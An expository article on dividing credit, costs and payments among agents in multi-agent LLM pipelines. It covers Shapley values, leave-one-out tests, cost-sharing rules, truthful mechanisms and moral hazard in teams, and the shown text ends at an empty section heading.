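Computing exact Shapley values for six agents requires running 63 coalitions, one for every non-empty subset. Leave-one-out requires only seven runs, one with the full team and one without each agent in turn. Lu and colleagues found that the two methods ranked agents similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the intervention. Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens. The saving was larger under replacement, where every run involves a full team, than under removal, where many of the extra runs needed for Shapley values involve small teams that use few tokens.

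Some of this agreement comes from agents that are obviously essential. When a team can't work without its orchestrator, both methods rank the orchestrator first. Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, and the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average. *Agent That Matters* also found leave-one-out a reliable stand-in, but its pipeline included one agent, the Product Manager, that could block everything.

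Leave-one-out does worst when agents duplicate each other's work. Two WorkBench agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. The correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values fell to 0.50 among independent workers and 0.10 among peers. In the running example, A and B are perfect substitutes, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit because each can cover for the other. A developer who removed both on that evidence would lose the whole 90.

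Leave-one-out did almost as well as Shapley at choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another in the order each method recommended and averaged task success over the sequence. Leave-one-out's average was 0.004 below Shapley's, and a typical average was 0.38. Leave-one-out is a reasonable first test for a developer who plans to change one agent and check the result.

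A developer can also save runs by drawing some orders of joining at random and averaging the increases over those instead of over all orders. In the running example, O's increase is 0, 60 or 90 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is about 37. A sample of 100 orders therefore estimates O's share with a standard error of about 3.7, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

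In 2017 Castro, Gómez, Molina and Tejada proposed a refinement called stratified sampling, which divides the possible cases into groups and samples each group separately. If the groups are O's possible positions in the order, one sample from each is enough here, because O's increase depends only on its position.

Sampling becomes necessary when each action counts as a separate contributor. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among the actions of four simulated agents over five steps. Those 20 actions form more than a million coalitions, but estimates from 1,000 samples typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers are in proportion, and large entries dominate it, so some small shares could still be far from their exact values.

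### Skipping coalitions that cannot work

In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce the amount of computation without sampling. Their method, DAG-Shapley, is for pipelines in which information never returns to an earlier agent, a layout called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). They tested it on a stock-trading system with seven agents. Three analysts study news, prices and company accounts, three outlook agents turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral views, and a trader makes the decision.

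The method first saves computation by not running coalitions that can't trade. To trade, a coalition needs the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent to connect them. There are seven ways to choose one or more analysts and seven ways to choose one or more outlook agents, so 49 of the 128 coalitions can trade. The method gives the other 79 a value of zero.

The second saving comes from reusing outputs. Each of the three analysts reads the same data in every coalition, so it needs only one call. An outlook agent's input depends only on which analysts are present, which gives seven possible inputs and 21 calls for the three outlook agents. The trader needs 49 calls, one for each working coalition. The total is 73 calls instead of 448, or 84% fewer. The shares matched the full calculation in every case that Xia and colleagues tested.

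Reusing an agent's output is exact only if the agent always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, one lucky answer from an analyst would raise the score of every coalition that reused it. An orchestrator that exchanges several rounds of messages with its workers also breaks the forward-only rule, so the method would need some adaptation for many of the pipelines that Lu and colleagues studied.

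HiveMind uses these shares to find the weakest agent and rewrite its prompt. Lu and colleagues doubted that removing agents was the right way to choose which prompt to rewrite, because an agent that contributes little may also have little room to improve. In their tests, rewriting the prompt of one agent chosen by removal-based Shapley values gave an average success rate of 44.2%. Choosing the agent by the measured effect of a better prompt gave 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values. The leave-one-out version also used 12% fewer tokens than the removal-based method.

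### The value of a broken pipeline

The earlier objection about mistaking an agent's position for its skill can also be raised against the zeros that make DAG-Shapley fast. Lu and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since removing the orchestrator did great damage but changing its model had very little effect. The results aren't conclusive, because GPT-OSS-120B may be a capable orchestrator, and Gao and colleagues' comparison suggests that a weaker one could have done much worse.

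Giving a coalition that can't trade a value of zero causes a further problem in HiveMind. Xia and colleagues measure value by the Sharpe ratio, the return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A working coalition that loses money can have a negative ratio, and so score below one that can't trade at all. If the values in the running example were −60 and −90 instead of 60 and 90, O's Shapley value would be −50 and each worker's −20. O would be the first agent to get a new prompt, even if it had only passed on the workers' bad advice.

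For payment, zero may be the right value. If no other orchestrator is available, the client gets nothing from A and B alone, and O's large share reflects that. Zero is harder to justify when a simple substitute exists, such as the generic plan that Lu and colleagues' software uses when the orchestrator's own plan is invalid. If A and B could earn 70 with a plan like that, O's leave-one-out contribution would be 20, which is a better estimate of what its planning adds. A developer could also keep O in every coalition and compare only the workers, but O would then get no share.

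### Differences that arise by chance

A language model may produce different outputs from the same input, so chance affects every measured contribution. Suppose each report's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two runs' scores then has a standard deviation of about 14, so B's contribution of 30 could easily be measured as 16 or 44. Averaging over 100 pairs of runs reduces that standard deviation to about 1.4.

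Developers can reduce this noise by changing as little as possible. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace a single event and rerun the pipeline only from that point. One of them, C3, samples alternatives to a message while keeping the earlier conversation fixed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the rest of the task after a change and reports a confidence interval for the effect. It excludes real tools with side effects. This is a serious limit in practice because rerunning a pipeline that sends emails could send them again.

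Even exact copies of a saved state may continue differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The copies disagreed with each other in 17 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 22 when it was 20%, because the snapshots left out the position in the stream of random numbers.

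Pakhomov and Nijkamp started the copies from the same random seed. The copies all agreed with one another but still differed from the original run in 9 and 20 states, so agreement between copies does not prove that a replay is faithful. Restoring the random-number stream's position removed every difference. This test used a fixed sequence of correct actions with no language model, and the final grade never changed, so it does not show how much such errors distort the credit shares of real agents.

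### Tracing content through one run

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns altogether. Their Semantic Shapley Value comes from the text of a single completed run, in five steps:

1. Take the grader's list of scoring points and find the statements in the final output that earned them.
2. Trace each statement back through the agents' messages. An agent may have introduced it, carried it over from an earlier message or derived it from other statements.
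3. Record which agent performed each step.
4. For each scoring point, list the smallest sets of agents whose steps are enough to produce it, and drop any set that contains a smaller one.
5. Treat each point as a small game, in which a coalition earns the point if it includes one of those sets. Add up the Shapley values of these games.

In the running example, suppose the report earns 90 for three findings worth 30 each. Only A found the first, only B found the second, and both found the third. O has to assemble all of them. The first finding needs O and A, so each gets 15. The second needs O and B, so they also get 15 each. The third needs O and either worker, so O gets 20 and the workers get 5 each. The totals are 50 for O and 20 each for A and B, the same as the ordinary Shapley values.

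Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods agree under three conditions. Whether a coalition earns each point must depend only on which agents are in it, the run must reveal every source of support, and no agent's output may hide or alter the effect of another's. Real pipelines can easily violate these conditions. For example, if agent A would have searched more widely without agent B, a run with both agents would not show it.

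The result also depends on a language model's judgement of what supports what. If O copies the third finding from A's message and the model misses that B had found it too, the shares become 45 for O, 30 for A and 15 for B. If the model instead classifies O as merely passing the findings along, the shares would be 0, 45 and 45 by the standard of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, in which agents that passed text through unchanged received nothing.

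The method did well in a test designed to meet its conditions. Three agents worked separately on each of 50 medical questions before their answers were combined. The traced shares had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a judge model that estimated the shares directly. Tracing took about 14 model calls per question, while the exact calculation took 96. With four agents, tracing saved 93% of the calls, but the correlation fell to 0.67. These figures exclude scoring points on which the grader gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, so they probably make every method look somewhat better than it is.

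Some errors were like the one in the running example. In one case, two agents identified the same skin infection, and either answer alone would have earned the point. The model credited only the first agent, rejecting the second's wording as too definite.

To check the traced links, Jiang and colleagues deleted the supposed source of a statement and reran the agent that had produced the statement. For 149 of 160 links, the statement usually disappeared, while a harmless rewording had almost no effect. This suggests that most reported links are real, but the test can't detect links that the model missed. They also repeated the tracing with four other models. Two shared only about 6% of their links with the original model, partly because models divide the same reasoning into steps of different sizes. The rankings of agents were much more stable, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. The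 method is therefore safer for ranking agents than for setting exact payments.

An agent that receives a low share of the credit can still do harm. In one branched workflow, several specialists did the substantive work and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. The final agent received very little credit, but deliberately corrupting it sharply reduced the score. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between an agent's contribution and its control over the final output.

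### Changing the metric: a medical audit

Lu and colleagues also kept the intervention the same and changed the metric. They audited MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation system in which one agent assigns the case, specialists discuss it, a lead physician summarises the discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and safety. They replaced each agent's model, GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured the effect on 100 diagnostic questions and 200 medical ethics questions.

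The agents ranked in almost opposite order on the two metrics. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points, the largest improvement from replacing any agent's model. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and ethics by 8, so its original model helped on both metrics.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the models used by the specialist, the reasoning reviewer and the agent that assigned cases. The original models seemed to harm the ethics score while adding little to accuracy. Replacing them raised the ethics score by 4 points and left accuracy unchanged. Removing agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points at the same depth, so the specialist's role was worth keeping even though its original model did worse on ethics.

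Some of these differences are small, such as a 1-point change in accuracy, which is one question in a hundred. A different substitute might also have changed the ranking. Still, the audit is a good reason to measure credit separately on each outcome that matters, because an average of accuracy and ethics could have hidden the specialist's opposite effects on the two.

### Tools as contributors

The same methods can measure a tool's contribution. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) keeps one agent fixed and treats its tools as the contributors. The agent answers a question with all its tools and then with various subsets of them. A subset's value is how close in meaning the answer produced with it is to the original answer, and each tool's contribution is its estimated Shapley value.

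In tests with GPT-4o-mini and up to eight tools, the relevant tool received an average share of 0.53 and unrelated tools 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of the seven questions. Removing the highest-ranked tool reduced similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-ranked tool.

These results show which tools affect the answer, but not whether they improve it. A faulty calculator would get a large share if the agent used its wrong result, because removing the calculator would change the answer. A developer could fix this by scoring correctness instead. The sampling method tests a fixed fraction of all subsets, about 130 of 256 for eight tools, so the number of tests still roughly doubles with each extra tool.

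Measuring contribution by removal can exaggerate the importance of a tool that everyone uses. Suppose workers A and B both need a search engine, T. If T counts as a contributor, the Shapley values are 32.5 each for T and the orchestrator, O, and 12.5 for each worker. T gets as much as O because the calculation includes no substitute for it. If switching to a rival search engine would lower the report's value only from 90 to 87, T's leave-one-out contribution, measured by replacement, is 3.

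It is less clear who should get the tool's share of the credit. One candidate is the agent that calls the tool, since a search engine is useful only when it receives a good query. Measurements of an agent's contribution often include its tools anyway. In Lu and colleagues' PlanCraft teams, most of the workers' credit went to the two with the full set of crafting tools, so some of it reflects access the developers granted. Replacing an agent's model helps to separate skill from access, because the new model keeps the same tools. Replacing the LiveCodeBench Coder's model reduced success in every layout, which suggests that the model's skill mattered as well as the Coder's exclusive right to edit.

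In training, credit needs to go to the caller's decisions. *TRACER* (2026) trains a system that decides how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context. Each decision earns credit for the tokens it saves, minus the extra cost that a learned model predicts later in the task. This score can't be used to train the tool itself.

Payment has to go to the vendor, because a tool can't own money. But a developer deciding which tools to keep needs a measure of the tool's own contribution, regardless of who sells it or which agent calls it. One record could serve these purposes if it listed the tool, the calling agent and the vendor separately.

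The list of contributors has to be settled before the shares are calculated, because different lists can give different shares for the same report and the same work. Suppose only A uses T, and neither can do anything without the other. If they count as one contributor, they get 20. If they count separately, they get 12.5 each, or 25 together, while B's share rises from 20 to 22.5 and O's falls from 50 to 42.5.

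## Sharing costs and paying contributors

Contributors may need to divide a bill as well as earnings, for example when agents share a server, a search index or a long document. The same mathematics applies if the value function is replaced with a cost function *c*(*S*), the lowest cost of serving only the agents in *S*. A division of the bill is in the core if no group pays more than it would on its own.

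### Dividing the cost of a shared index

Suppose agents X, Y and Z search one index of documents. X needs only recent documents, which would cost 10 to index. Y needs a larger index costing 20, and Z needs one costing 40. Each larger index contains the smaller ones, so Z's index serves all three.

In 1973 Littlechild and Owen solved the same problem for an airport runway, which has to be long enough for the largest aircraft using it. Their method splits the cost of each additional stretch equally among the users who need it.

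| Part of the index | Cost | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by all three | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Needed by Y and Z | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Needed by Z alone | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 28.33 |

These charges are also the Shapley values. X adds 10 to the cost if it joins first and nothing otherwise, because any index that Y or Z has already bought covers X's needs. X comes first in a third of the possible joining orders, so it pays 10/3.

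Simpler rules do worse. An equal split would charge X 13.33, more than the 10 it would pay alone. Charging each agent only the cost it adds to the full group would collect 20 from Z and nothing from the others, leaving half the bill unpaid.

Both problems occur outside textbook examples. Eriksen and Kazempour (2026), in *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, compared ways to divide the penalties that 19 Danish electricity consumers incurred when their use differed from forecasts. Pooling their errors cut the total penalty by 10%, but a flat rate per unit of electricity charged some consumers more than twice what they would have paid alone. The paper also proves that charging each consumer the cost it adds can fail to cover the supplier's costs.

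Serial cost sharing, which Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker proposed in 1992, divides a cost among users who demand different amounts of a service. It first calculates the cost as if everyone demanded as little as the smallest user, and splits that equally. It then raises the others to the level of the second-smallest user, splits the extra cost among them, and continues in this way. For the index, all three users split the first 10, the two with larger needs split the next 10, and Z pays the last 20. These shares match the Shapley values because the cost depends only on the largest need.

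The Shapley value and serial cost sharing can differ when the cost depends on total demand. Suppose three agents send 1, 2 and 3 requests to a congested server, and the cost is the square of the total, 36. The Shapley values are 6, 12 and 18. Serial sharing starts with the cost if each agent sent one request, which is 9, so each pays 3. If the two heavier users each sent 2 requests, the cost would rise to 25, and they split the extra 16 equally. The heaviest user alone pays the last 11 for its third request, so the bills are 3, 11 and 22.

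If the heaviest user doubles its requests to 6, the lightest user's charge stays at 3 under serial sharing but rises from 6 to 9 under the Shapley value. Serial sharing is therefore attractive when one agent might flood a server that others depend on.

### Choosing whom to serve

The operator's task is harder when owners can decline the service and only they know what it is worth to them. The operator would like the owners to report those values truthfully, the charges to cover the cost exactly, and the service to go to the group with the largest total benefit after costs. Economists call this last goal efficiency, which differs from the efficiency axiom in cooperative game theory. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no method can always achieve all three. *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 2001) studies this conflict for services where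 adding a user to a group costs no more than adding the same user to a smaller group within it.

A case with two owners shows why the goals conflict. An index costs 20 whether one or both use it, and it is worth *a* to the first owner and *b* to the second. Buying it is best when *a* + *b* is at least 20.

To have no reason to misreport the index's value, the first owner must pay 20 − *b* if the purchase goes ahead. If the price were higher, an owner who values the index at slightly more than 20 − *b* would gain by understating its value and preventing the purchase. If the price were lower, an owner who values it at slightly less than 20 − *b* would gain by exaggerating. The second owner must pay 20 − *a* for the same reason. If both value the index at 15, each pays 5, and the operator collects only half the cost.

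The operator could add a fee that each owner pays whether or not the purchase happens. To keep reports truthful, each fee can depend only on the other owner's report, so call the fees *f*(*b*) and *g*(*a*). Four cases show that they cannot always balance the budget:

- If both values are 15, the fees must raise the missing 10, so *f*(15) + *g*(15) = 10.
- If both values are 5, there is no purchase, so *f*(5) + *g*(5) = 0.
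- If the values are 15 and 5, the prices already add up to 20, so *f*(5) + *g*(15) = 0.
- If the values are 5 and 15, then likewise *f*(15) + *g*(5) = 0.

The first two cases require the four fees to total 10, while the last two require the same four fees to total 0.

An operator who must cover the cost can use the Shapley mechanism. The operator offers each owner the service at its Shapley share of the cost, drops anyone who refuses, recalculates the shares and repeats until everyone left accepts. Lying doesn't help an owner, because the remaining owners' shares never fall when someone drops out.

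Worthwhile purchases can fail under this approach. Suppose the shared index costs 40 and is worth 5 to X, 12 to Y and 25 to Z, a total of 42. Z refuses to pay its share of 28.33. X and Y then need only the smaller index, for which they would pay 5 and 15, but Y refuses. X refuses to pay 10 alone, so nobody gets an index. *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* shows that the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss among methods that balance the budget and prevent agents from gaining by misreporting together.

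### Hiding flexibility

Agents can also misreport when they need a service. *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility* (Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi, 2026) models customers who each state a time window, with a fixed cost per session however many customers share it. Suppose a session on a rented machine costs 100, and three agents can use it at hours 0–2, 1–4 and 3–5. Two sessions are enough for all three agents. The only core division charges the first and third agents 100 each and the second nothing, because the second can join either session.

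Now the first agent claims it is free only until 0.5, and the third claims it is free only from 3.5. The second agent can then share only with the third. The nucleolus, the rule that gives priority to the worst-treated coalition, now charges the agents 100, 50 and 50. The third agent has saved 50 at the expense of the second, which told the truth.

The first agent's lie is enough to cause this change, and the third agent's lie alone would have no effect. The first agent saves nothing by lying, so the manipulation is most plausible when one firm owns both agents.

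Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi prove that with four or more customers, every rule that always chooses from the core lets some group of misreporters reduce its combined bill. Their proof uses one set of reports that could come from two situations. In the first, the true core division charges the second customer 100 and the third nothing. In the other, these charges are reversed. After the misreports, the core requires only that the two pay 100 between them. The rule must charge the second customer the full 100 to deter lying in the first situation, and the third customer the full 100 to deter it in the other. The operator can't do both because the reports are the same in each situation.

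The result holds even when customers hide only a tiny part of their windows. However, a core rule can prevent any customer from gaining by lying alone. If one end of every window is checked, a rule that resists lying by groups exists for up to five customers instead of three. If all customers have the same verified deadline, an equal split works for any number. In a pipeline, logs could help verify these times by showing when each agent received its inputs.

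### Paying from a fixed budget

A platform could also set payments without asking anyone about costs. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, analyse a platform with a budget *B* that announces a payment rule and lets each contributor decide whether to take part. Contributors know their own costs, while the platform knows only who joined and the value *v*(*S*) that they produce together. The paper compares two rules for paying a participant *i*:

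- Shapley payment: *B* × φᵢ(*S*) / *v*(*S*), where φᵢ(*S*) is the Shapley value among the participants.
- Marginal-contribution payment: *B* × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)] / *v*(*S*).

An outcome is stable, or a pure Nash equilibrium, if no participant would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Under Shapley payments, there may be no stable outcome. In a four-agent example, agent 3 always gains by taking part, but the other three keep joining and leaving. Starting with agents 1, 2 and 3, agent 1 leaves, 4 joins, 2 leaves, 1 joins, 4 leaves and 2 joins, which restores the original group. Each move gains the agent less than 1% of the budget, so a small cost of joining or leaving could stop the cycle.

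Marginal-contribution payments always have a pure Nash equilibrium under three conditions. Each contributor's cost *c*ᵢ must be below the budget, extra contributors must never reduce the value, and returns must diminish, meaning that a contributor adds no more to a large group than to a smaller one within it. The proof gives each group a score, *v*(*S*) multiplied by (1 − *c*ᵢ/*B*) for every member. Joining is profitable exactly when

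(1 − *c*ᵢ/*B*) × *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) > *v*(*S*),

which is also when joining raises the score. Leaving is likewise profitable only when it raises the score. There are finitely many groups, so the score can't keep rising, and the moves must end.

The outcome may still be poor. Anagnostides and colleagues measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the highest value the platform could afford if it knew every cost, divided by the value of the worst equilibrium. Their bound depends on λ, the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget:

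price of anarchy ≤ (2 − λ)/(1 − λ)

If no contributor costs more than a tenth of the budget *B*, the best affordable team is worth at most about 2.11 times the equilibrium team *S*. If contributor *i*, whose cost is *c*ᵢ, chooses to stay out of *S*, it would add at most *v*(*S*) × *c*ᵢ/(*B* − *c*ᵢ) to the team's value. The best team's costs fit within the budget, so these limits add up to at most *v*(*S*)/(1 − λ) for its members missing from *S*, where λ is the largest share of the budget that any contributor can cost. The best team is therefore worth at most *v*(*S*) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)], or about 2.11 × *v*(*S*) when λ = 0.1.

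No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee the platform more than half the possible value. Suppose the budget is 90 and four contributors are equally valuable. Two have no costs, and the other two have costs of 31 each. Once the two without costs join, a rule that treats equal contributors equally can offer a third at most 30, so the other two stay out. The platform gets half the possible value, although covering all four contributors' costs would take only 62. The paper extends the result to rules that treat equal contributors differently.

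Shapley payments can produce a better result than marginal payments, even though marginal payments guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose the operator owns O in the running example and has 45 to pay workers A and B, whose costs are 20 each. Marginal payments offer each worker 15 if both join, so only one takes part and the report is worth 60. Shapley payments offer 22.5 each, so both join and the report is worth 90. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that when agents learn from repeated play, the guarantee for average value under both rules approaches a factor of 2 as individual costs become small relative to the budget.

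These results don't apply to a pipeline that must also pay an essential orchestrator. The workers add value only when O is present, so returns increase, whereas the results require them to diminish. Marginal payments would also exceed a budget of 90, because the leave-one-out contributions total 150.

Scaling the payments down to 90 would solve the budget problem, but contributors might still not join. A contributor that joins alone produces nothing and receives nothing, so it stays out if it has any costs. An empty pipeline is therefore an equilibrium, as it is under Shapley payments. The operator can avoid this by running O itself, because the workers' contributions to O have diminishing returns.

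### Subtracting running costs

An operator that knows what each agent costs to run can include those costs in the credit calculation. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, defines a coalition's net value as

*U*(*C*) = *V*(*C*) − the sum of its members' activation costs.

*V* already subtracts costs that depend on the team as a whole, such as delays and duplicated work. An activation cost covers one agent's tokens and computing. Eslami's rule calls an agent only if the agent is expected to add more to *V* than its activation cost. It then assigns credit using Shapley values of *U*.

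Suppose O costs 10 to run, A costs 5 and B costs 25. Subtracting these costs from the original Shapley values of 50, 20 and 20 gives net Shapley values of 40, 15 and −5. B is still worth including despite its negative value, because it adds 30 to a team of O and A for a cost of 25, raising the pipeline's profit from 45 to 50. But a payment of 20 wouldn't cover B's costs, so its vendor would refuse the work.

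B's credit is negative because the calculation subtracts B's cost of 25 even in coalitions where B has nothing useful to do. If coalitions can leave members idle, the net shares become 28.33 for O, 15.83 for A and 5.83 for B. Adding back each vendor's cost gives payments of 38.33, 20.83 and 30.83, which total 90 and leave every vendor with a profit.

That correction gives vendors a reason to exaggerate their costs. If B's true cost were 15, its vendor would receive 25.83 by reporting 15 and 30.83 by reporting 25. Eslami considers Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, a general method that rewards truthful reporting, but notes that they usually don't balance the budget. The paper leaves open whether they would work with estimated contributions.

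Eslami tested the calling rule on 500 simulated tasks with eight artificial agents and no language models. The rule reached 99.5% of the best possible net value while calling about two agents per task, compared with 38.8% when every agent took part. That share fell to as low as 66% when returns didn't diminish or the value estimates were noisy. The rule starts with no agents and stops when the most useful addition isn't worth its cost, so it could fail completely when an orchestrator is essential. In the running example, it would never call anyone unless O was already included.

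Auctions are another way to deal with private costs. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes an auction that assigns steps in a known workflow to model providers based on the costs they report. Its payments make truthful reporting the best strategy for providers and minimise the user's expected payment. The calculation covers the whole workflow because using a cheaper model for one step can require more context to be reprocessed at other steps.

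*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) has agents bid for successive steps. Under second-price auctions, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, subsidies could grow without limit. First-price auctions avoided subsidies, and agents learned to bid low enough to keep a profit. This approach relies on competition, so an essential agent with no rival would be a problem.

### Payment schemes in 2026

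Some companies have begun to pay for content according to its estimated contribution. In May 2026, Parallel, which sells web search for AI agents, launched a programme called Index. It estimates each source's Shapley value in an agent's work and pays website owners based on that estimate (Parallel, 2026). Content earns more if it is hard to replace or if agents use it in valuable work. Publishers can see which queries their pages help answer and how often agents refer to those pages.

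Fortune (2026), itself a member of Index, reported that Index initially covers only agents using Parallel's tools and that the company shares advertising revenue with publications. It contrasted this arrangement with Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which lets a publisher charge AI crawlers a flat price per request. A flat price is easier to check, because under Index publishers depend on Parallel's estimates of both a task's value and their share of it.

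The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* described a Google pilot that pays publishers according to how much their content contributes to AI answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported in September that Google was expanding such a scheme, although some critics were sceptical. Publishers can also license their work collectively. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that in November Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search.

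Payments for tools can be simpler because the seller sets a price in advance. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* describes how x402, a web payment standard, handles a purchase. The server replies to a request with its terms, the buyer's software returns a signed authorisation, and the server reports the settlement. A July 2026 update to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, made it easier to meter individual tool calls.

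Paying per call avoids calculating anyone's contribution, but the operator bears the risk that a call adds nothing. If A and B each charge O 15 and return the same findings, O still owes 30. Spending limits may not prevent this waste. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the wallets' controls apply to single payments, not sequences of them, so an orchestrator could keep every call within its limit and still spend more than the finished report is worth.

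## Hidden effort and free riding

The payment schemes described so far assume that an agent does its work properly once it joins a pipeline. But a subagent can save money by searching fewer sources or running on a cheaper model, and the operator may see only the finished report. Economists call this moral hazard, which occurs when someone puts in too little effort because nobody can observe it and others bear part of the loss. In a team it leads to free riding, since an agent that shirks keeps all the savings but shares the loss with everyone else.

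### Why sharing the output weakens effort

Suppose A and B each do half of a job. Either can spend 30 on effort, which raises the output by 50, and they split the output equally. If both work, the output is 100 and each has 20 left after spending 30. If only B works, the output is 50 and A receives 25 without spending anything, so A is better off shirking. A is also better off shirking if B shirks, because working would earn A only 25 for the 30 it spends. B faces the same choice, so neither works and they miss out on a joint profit of 40.

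Unequal shares don't help, because each agent needs at least 60% of the output to cover its costs. More complicated rules fail too. A will work only if its payment falls by at least 30 when the output drops from 100 to 50. B's payment must also fall by at least 30, because the operator can't tell which of them shirked. The two payments would have to fall by 60 in total, but the output falls by only 50.

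Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for teams of any size. Let agent *i* choose effort *a*ᵢ at a cost of *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), let *x* be the team's output, and let *s*ᵢ(*x*) be the agent's payment. The payments depend only on *x* and always add up to it. For smooth payment rules, the proof compares two conditions:

- Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much output as it costs: ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).
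- An agent has no reason to change its effort when a little more would add exactly as much to its own payment as it costs: *s*ᵢ′(*x*) × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

Both can hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1 for every agent, which means each agent gains a dollar whenever the output rises by a dollar. But the payments add up to the output, so their total can rise by only one dollar, which is a contradiction when there are two or more agents.

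*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that also covers payment rules with sudden jumps. At the efficient level, an agent that lets output fall by one dollar saves about one dollar's worth of effort. To deter shirking, every agent's payment must then fall by about a dollar, so a team of *n* agents must lose about *n* dollars when output falls by only one.

The theorem assumes that agents can adjust their effort in small steps. If A and B could only work or shirk, and working cost 20 instead of 30, an equal split would be enough to get both to work.

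An operator can also do better by measuring each agent's contribution separately, as in the tests that remove or replace agents. This only works if agents try as hard in test runs as in ordinary ones. Even then, requiring the shares to add up to the output can discourage useful work. In the running example, A adds 30 to what O and B produce, but if it is paid its Shapley value of 20, it won't make an effort that costs it 25. Leave-one-out payments would fix this, but they would total more than the report is worth.

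### Penalties that take money out of the team

A and B will both work if each receives 50 when the output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. An agent that shirks then saves 30 and loses 50. This penalty is possible because the payments no longer have to add up to the output. If the team produces only 50, the money goes to someone outside the team. Holmström argued that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, whose members divide everything among themselves. A client who pays a fixed price only for work that passes an acceptance test has a similar arrangement.

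The threat may not be believable. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out that once the agents have produced 50, both would rather cancel the contract and share the money. An outsider with a right to the money would object, which makes the penalty more credible, but *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) observes that the outsider has a moral hazard of its own. In the example, the outsider gets nothing if both agents work and 50 if one shirks. It could pay A 25 to shirk, which is more than the 20 that A would earn by working, and keep the other 25. Lowering the bonuses doesn't remove this temptation, because a bonus must be at least 30 to make an agent work, and the outsider and A together gain from A's shirking whenever the bonus is above 20.

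Both agents shirking also remains an equilibrium. If A expects B to shirk, A can't reach 100 alone and would spend 30 for nothing.

Chance makes the penalty harder to use in larger teams. Suppose an agent that works still fails one time in ten. Two working agents both succeed 81% of the time, so a bonus of 50 is worth 40.5 on average and still covers the effort. Five working agents all succeed only 59% of the time, so the bonus is worth 29.5 and no longer covers the effort. Nobody works, even though each agent's effort would add 45 on average. Requiring only four successes weakens the incentive further, because an agent that shirked would still get its bonus about two thirds of the time. Kvaløy and Olsen (2013), in *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, find that a bonus above a threshold is the best scheme in a continuing relationship when the employer sees only total output. They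 also find that the team becomes less efficient as it grows, unless one agent's good results tend to coincide with another's bad ones.

Rasmusen shows that a team can get efficient effort from its members while keeping all the money in the team, if they dislike risk enough. When output is too low, a lottery picks one agent to receive everything and the rest pay a fine. An agent that shirks therefore trades a certain payment for a gamble it dislikes. If any rule that keeps all the money in the team can produce efficient effort, this "massacre" contract can. The contract seems less promising for large AI vendors, which can spread small losses over thousands of jobs.

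*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes repeated work as a standard alternative to an outsider who takes the money. Suppose A and B share equally and both stop working for good once either has shirked. Shirking earns 25 today instead of 20 but gives up 20 on every later job, so working is worthwhile if there is at least a one in five chance of another job each time. A subagent that exists for a single run has no later jobs to lose, though its vendor may.

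An operator that can't get efficient effort from everyone still has to decide whose incentives should be strongest. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) find that an agent's incentives should be proportional to its own productivity and to how strongly its work complements that of productive colleagues. This would mean stronger incentives for an orchestrator whose planning makes the workers' searches more useful, even if its own output is small.

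### Cheaper models and fewer tokens

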